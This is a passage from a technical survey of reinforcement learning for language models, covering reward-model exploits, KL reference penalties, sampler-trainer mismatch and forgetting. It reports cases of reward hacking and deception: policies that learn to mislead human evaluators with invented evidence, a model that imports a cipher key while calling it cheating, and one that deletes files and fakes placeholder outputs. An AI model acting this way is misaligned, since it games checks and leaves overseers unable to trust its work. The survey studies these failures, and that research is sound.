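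The exception was version 12. On conversations from user traffic, its win rate against the previous version, as judged by the reward model, was 70.7%, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it was only 43.7%. In the trial, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved beyond the region where the reward model was reliable. They now keep the win rate on user traffic below 65% per version and aim for 60%, and the next three versions did better. The threshold serves the same purpose as the 1-nat tolerance, but it is based largely on one failure.

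### New exploits after a correction

Correcting the reward model once may not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. After training exposed a set of exploits, they retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted those exploits. A new policy trained against the retrained reward model still improved at first on an outside benchmark and then got worse, mostly because of different exploits. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had hardly changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, so it gave no sign of the problem.

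The paper's own method, Dynalize, checks much more often. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can then add a penalty for one of these habits, and a second model applies that penalty to all later responses. Both kinds of run lasted 200 updates and used a per-update limit.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
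|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without the penalties, about 60% of the counselor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the "Okay" openings increased just as fast until a penalty covered them. Even frequent checks therefore correct an exploit only after it appears.

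GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counseling benchmark, so the results may favor Dynalize. A second judge also found that quality declined when training used the reward model alone.

### When evaluators make mistakes

Checking again helps only if evaluators can still tell good outputs from bad ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After reinforcement learning, they approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though correctness barely changed. On the questions, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it with one reward model, and 46.7% before and 70.2% after with another.

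The policies had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. If the same evaluators rechecked the reward, they would approve more wrong answers than at the start, and a retrained reward model would learn from those mistaken approvals. Wen and colleagues didn't retrain in rounds, so they didn't measure how such errors accumulate.

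Slow change may make the problem worse. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Similarly, if evaluators choose between two responses from the current policy that share a fault, their choice gives no information about it. A single counseling reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so an evaluator who sees only that reply has no reason to mark it down.

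Experiments with a gold scorer can't detect this problem, because the scorer's judgment is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The experiments by Wolf, Ackermann, Asghari and their colleagues have the same limitation.

Asghari and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help evaluators, for example by explaining why one response is better so that a person can check the explanation, or by debating each other. They didn't test either idea. Dynalize addresses part of the problem by having a model read 32 responses together, which can detect a habit that comparisons of single responses would miss. Its penalties still depend on how well that model judges the responses. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs from the policy's internal activity. The technique had spotted flaws that researchers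 deliberately trained into a model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on this policy's outputs.

The guarantee from a fixed reference penalty doesn't require people to judge new kinds of output, but people can misjudge π_0's responses too. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more than 40% of the model's wrong answers to questions even before reinforcement learning.

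## Why many recent recipes dropped the reference penalty

A reference penalty guards against a reward that fails far from π_0 and needs no new labels, but many developers have stopped using one. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn. Developers are now also dropping it from recipes for agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns with tools such as a command line.

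### What developers limit now

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, starts from a method with a KL penalty and removes the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. Its authors tried a small penalty and settled on none (β = 0). *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Dang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a baseline objective with PPO-style clipping and no reference penalty.

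Moonshot AI's recipes from *Kimi K2* (2025) to *Kimi K3* (2026) have no KL penalty and no reference policy, according to Lambert. Lambert must mean that they have no penalty for drifting from a fixed model, because Moonshot trained K2 with a method, analyzed by Xu and colleagues, that penalizes distance from the old policy.

Other recipes kept a reference penalty. NVIDIA's ProRL combines a very weak one with resets, and the open-source training library open-instruct has a fixed β of 0.05 in its code. Ivison and colleagues built on that library and set the value to zero. (Lambert is one of their co-authors, so the lecture and the paper aren't independent witnesses.)

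### Rewards that programs compute

Lambert argues that regularization is changing because verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem works as well on a response of 4,000 tokens as on one of 100. Unlike the reward model in the length example, it doesn't depend on which responses people compared, so staying close to π_0 does less to keep the reward accurate.

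Tests of computer tasks are easier to fool. In the TMax dataset, each task comes with a program that inspects the result. For a later version of the paper, Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, look for faults in all 14,601 tasks. It judged 76.4% of the checking programs too weak, so a model could pass without fully completing the task. In another 10.9%, the answer or the tests were already among the files the model started with. Only 7.7% of the tasks had no fault. GPT 5.6 Sol repaired most of the others, and the researchers dropped the rest.

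These figures come from one model's assessments, and a weak test does harm only if the policy exploits the weakness. Training on the original tasks clearly taught the policy something useful, since it raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark of terminal tasks, from 16.1% to 28.8%.

In a light check of the trained model's benchmark runs, Ivison and colleagues also found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model was supposed to recover a cipher's key by analyzing the cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's code. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected summary by hand. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark's tests, but a weaker test during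 training might have rewarded them.

Training with right-or-wrong rewards often uses AI judges too. *GLM-5* used "judge models or evaluation systems" to mark answers right or wrong in its reasoning stage, which covers mathematics, science, code and tool use. A policy trained without a reference penalty can learn to fool such a judge, as one did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. Rad and colleagues found that a faulty test suite can do similar damage.

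GLM-5 also had a later stage for general conversation, in which learned reward models supplied part of the reward. The report warns that reward models that output only a score are more susceptible to reward hacking, while language models that write an evaluation are more robust but noisier. The developers combined both kinds with fixed rules. They also added responses written by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic answers. These measures are meant to make the reward more accurate rather than to limit distance from π_0. The report describes no reference penalty for this stage, and Lambert's argument about verifiable rewards doesn't cover it because part of the reward is learned.

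### Slower learning

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write CUDA kernels (programs for graphics processors) over several rounds of feedback. When the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text, its developers tried a reference penalty with β = 0.001. The reward then leveled off, so they replaced the penalty with a tight cap on the size of the gradient, which limits each update, and this worked in their setting.

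Ivison and colleagues had a similar experience. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward.

Even β = 0.001 could hold a model back, possibly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response and agents write very long responses. If the policy differs from π_0 by 0.05 nats at each token of a 20,000-token response, the total is 1,000 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then 1, as much as the whole reward for a task scored 0 or 1. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. Many of these small differences could be harmless changes in how the model words its reasoning.

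A specific exploit can incur a much smaller penalty. If π_0 takes some shortcut once in a million attempts, a policy that always takes it but otherwise behaves like π_0 is 13.8 nats away. At β = 0.001, this adds a penalty of only 0.014. So a penalty can be strong enough to slow the broad changes that long reasoning requires but too weak to discourage a short exploit. Developers who drop a penalty of this size give up little protection against such exploits.

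Recipes without the reference penalty may give up more protection against gradual degeneration, which changes many tokens and therefore adds many nats of KL divergence from the starting model. This would fit the milder collapses in the TMax runs and the overlong responses in He and colleagues' ablation without π_0.

The reports also don't establish how much the reward lost under the penalty would have improved the model. Ivison and colleagues compared the penalized and unpenalized runs by reward and give no benchmark scores for the penalized ones. If three-quarters of the original tests were too weak, some of the extra reward without a penalty may have come from passing tests without doing the task. The benchmark gains show that most of the extra reward must have reflected real improvement, but they don't show how a penalized model would have scored.

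### Two programs that disagree

In long agent tasks, training often breaks down because of the mismatch that Qi and colleagues described between the program that generates responses (the sampler) and the one that computes updates (the trainer). This mismatch has little to do with π_0.

Zheng and colleagues separate this gap from the change in the weights. For each token,

π_new(trainer) / π_old(sampler) = [π_old(trainer) / π_old(sampler)] × [π_new(trainer) / π_old(trainer)].

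The first factor on the right compares the two programs at the same weights. The second is PPO's ordinary probability ratio.

Suppose the sampler chose a token with probability 0.10, but the trainer calculates 0.04 for it at the same weights. An update then raises the trainer's probability to 0.044. PPO's ratio is 0.044/0.04 = 1.1, well within the clipping range. The full ratio is 0.044/0.10 = 0.44, so the sample should get less than half the weight PPO gives it. Clipping doesn't catch this mismatch because PPO's ratio leaves out the sampler's probability.

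The gap arises partly because the two programs use different low-level routines, which round numbers differently, and partly because samplers often run in a mode where the same input can give slightly different outputs. The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change the output much more. Zheng and colleagues study a remedy called Routing Replay, which makes the trainer use the experts that were active under the old policy.

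GLM-5 had a related problem. At every token, the model attends only to the 2,048 earlier positions it selects as most relevant. Performance dropped drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning when the model used fast selection routines that didn't always return the same positions. A slower routine that always gave the same result fixed the problem. Ivison and colleagues greatly reduced the largest gaps in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by computing its final layer at higher numerical precision.

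Agent training also makes the samples older. A terminal task can take a long time, so the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the weights. A single response may then contain text from several versions of the policy.

Length makes the mismatch worse. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 at each token, the difference over a response of 20,000 tokens is typically about 1.4, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 4. In the TMax runs, instability grew after 10 turns by the model and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Tasks with few turns are probably easier in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Lambert concludes from such experience that developers of agents now have to prevent drift from the sampler rather than drift from the initial model.

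### Masking the gap

The usual fix is a mask, which removes a token from the update when the probabilities differ too much. *GLM-5* uses a mask called IcePop in its reasoning stage. If the first factor in Zheng and colleagues' formula is between 1/2 and 2, IcePop multiplies the token's contribution by that factor. Otherwise, it drops the token. In the example above, the factor is 0.4, so IcePop drops the token. Unlike PPO's clipping, it does so whether the advantage is positive or negative.

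This mask doesn't limit how far the policy moves, because it compares two calculations of the old policy's probabilities. The GLM-5 recipe also includes PPO's clipping, but its developers write that they trained entirely on samples from the current policy. If that means one update per batch, every PPO ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The learning rate would then be the main limit on the size of each update, and nothing in the objective would limit total drift from the starting model.

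The GLM-5 developers use a simpler mask for agent tasks. Storing every version of the policy that helped generate a response would be impractical, so they record the sampler's token probabilities and compare the current policy's probabilities with those directly. If the ratio between the two falls outside a set range, the token contributes nothing to the update. They also discard a response if the oldest version that wrote part of it is too many versions behind the current policy.

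Other recipes differ mainly in how they measure the gap. Moonshot's Kimi models mask tokens when the logarithm of the ratio falls outside an interval, a method Lambert groups with IcePop. IcePop's range of 1/2 to 2 for the ratio is equivalent to ±0.69 for its logarithm. The TMax recipe uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 on the change in a token's probability. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that drops a whole response if the KL divergence between the sampler and the current policy exceeds a threshold at any token.

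All of these limits are local. The GLM-5 developers copy the trainer's weights to the sampler after every few updates, and the mask then measures change from those new weights, just as PPO's clipping measures change from a new starting point with each batch.

We can also infer little about what a policy has learned from a small gap between the sampler and the trainer. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares several methods on a benchmark of search tasks. Two of them ended with the same KL divergence from the sampler, about 0.0033 nats, but the first earned a reward of 0.337 and the second no more than 0.30. Log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that the trainer gives to the generated tokens, was 0.50 for the first and about 0.31 for the second. The paper uses log-perplexity as a sign of how far a policy has moved.

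Developers may have put more work into the sampler gap partly because they can see when it makes training collapse. The reward falls and the run is lost, whereas the reward rises when a policy finds an exploit. Zheng and colleagues define stable training as steady improvement in both the training reward and benchmark scores, without abrupt changes inside the model. A policy that slowly learned to exploit its tests could meet all of this definition except the improvement in benchmark scores, and could meet that too if the benchmarks had the same weakness.

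### Staying close without a penalty

A policy that learns from its own samples may stay fairly close to π_0 even if the objective doesn't penalize drift. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on fixed example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no reference penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings, then used benchmarks unrelated to the new task to measure how much each had forgotten.

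At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Supervised training caused much more forgetting, especially on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracked KL(π_0, π), measured on prompts from the new task. They studied this in a small network that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. A quadratic curve relating KL divergence to the loss of accuracy on clothing had an R² of 0.96, and the same curve fit both training methods. Measures of how much the weights had changed predicted that loss far less well, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58.

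The value of 0.96, which Lambert's lecture quotes, comes from this small network. For the language models it was 0.71.

The small network also allowed a direct test of the explanation. The researchers worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence from π_0, then trained a model on them with supervised learning. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting apparently depended on the final policy rather than on the algorithm used to reach it.

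Reinforcement learning tends to keep the policy close to the starting model, π_0, because it can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. In a comparison of four methods on the science questions, the two that trained on the policy's own samples stayed closer to π_0 than the two that used fixed data. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference to this distance.

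Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges, under suitable conditions, to the policy with the smallest KL(π, π_0) among those that always earn a reward of 1. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is π_0 restricted to the responses that earn a reward of 1.

### The nearest policy with full reward

The theorem doesn't require the reward to be correct. In the earlier example of a faulty checker, π_0 gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time. The nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps this three-to-one ratio and is 0.92 nats from π_0. A policy that always answers correctly is 1.20 nats away, so the preference for nearby policies favors the one that keeps the wrong answers.

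On a harder problem, the result is worse. If π_0 is correct 1% of the time and exploits the checker 10% of the time, the nearest policy with full reward uses the exploit 91% of the time. (Real networks can depart from these proportions in either direction, as Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed.)

The theorem is also about minimizing KL(π, π_0), whereas measured forgetting tracked KL(π_0, π), and the nearest policy in one direction may not be near in the other. In the first example, π_0 gives rejected answers 60% of the time and the final policy never does, so KL(π_0, π) is infinite. Training never reaches that limit, however, and in the small network both directions predicted forgetting well, with R² values of 0.93 and 0.96.

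Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study methods that generate new samples but learn from slightly old ones. The agent recipes for GLM-5 and TMax work this way.

### Forgetting with and without the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty's contribution directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, which were instruction following, general knowledge, and Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics, and on two safety tests.

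GRPO caused about as much forgetting with the reference penalty's weight β set to 0 as with β = 0.05, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The runs made each update right after sampling, so clipping had no effect. Those with β = 0 therefore limited neither the size of each update nor the total drift, yet they caused little forgetting. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, GRPO with the penalty raised accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks, while supervised training raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered performance on the other tasks by 36.4 points.

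Chen and colleagues also attribute this to training on the policy's own samples. The samples can be somewhat old. In supervised training, the model forgot much less when it generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which is some reassurance about training agents on old samples.

They found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52 across the runs where they measured both. The table shows some exceptions. "Self-training" means supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers.

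| Model | New task | Training | KL(π_0, π) in nats | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 1.5B | General knowledge | Self-training | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Llama 1B | Instructions | Supervised | 61.1 | 26.2 points |

The first row also shows that a policy trained on its own samples doesn't always stay close to π_0. This Llama model moved 70.6 nats on Countdown despite a penalty of 0.05, although it showed no measurable forgetting. The penalty acts on the divergence in the other direction, so the two figures don't conflict. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the initial policy did.

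Forgetting can also build up when developers train for several goals in turn. *GLM-5* reports that consecutive stages of reinforcement learning can gradually erode skills from earlier ones. The developers added a final stage to restore them, in which checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers. The policy writes a response, and each token's advantage is

A = ln[π_teacher(token) / π(token)].

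The average of this over the policy's own samples is −KL(π, π_teacher), so the stage pulls the policy back toward its teachers. It has the form of a reference penalty without any reward, and the developers apply it after the other training instead of during it. Reinforcement learning had already changed some of the teachers, so the stage would also restore any exploits they had learned.

### A run with β = 0

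Lambert shows a longer run, without a penalty, that applied GRPO to OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with no supervised training on example answers beforehand. The verifiable reward climbed over about a million sampled responses. The KL divergence from the initial model, π_0, rose at first and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls a healthy shape.

The curve shows that divergence does not have to keep growing without a penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs against learned reward models, by contrast, the divergence grew roughly quadratically. One reason for the difference may be that a verifiable reward has a maximum. Once the policy solves most of the problems it can solve, the advantages shrink and the updates stop pointing in a consistent direction.

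But divergence also levels off when a policy has fully learned an exploit, as it did at 6.9 nats in the earlier two-response example, so the same curve could come from either kind of run. Lambert notes that developers still watch the KL divergence during training, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. This check can work even when β = 0, but a specific exploit of 7 or 14 nats would be hard to notice in a run where ordinary learning moves the policy much further.

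### Little forgetting and little reward hacking

Both studies of forgetting measure whether a model keeps its earlier abilities. Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which a model raises its score on the training tasks without achieving the intended goal. The policies in these studies had little opportunity to do this, because a program checked for correct answers or successful actions, so the reward closely matched the goal.

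A policy can learn an exploit without losing other abilities. Suppose it goes from gaming its coding tests on 0.1% of tasks to 10%, and otherwise behaves as before, so its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stay the same. KL(π_0, π), the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, is only 0.10 nats, because it gives little weight to behavior that π_0 rarely showed. The divergence in the other direction, which the reference penalty uses, is 0.37 nats.

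The TMax results show that the two can occur together. Ivison and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model only on terminal tasks, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. A model from the same project deleted documents and then replaced them with placeholders, reasoning that the evaluation would probably check only the final state.
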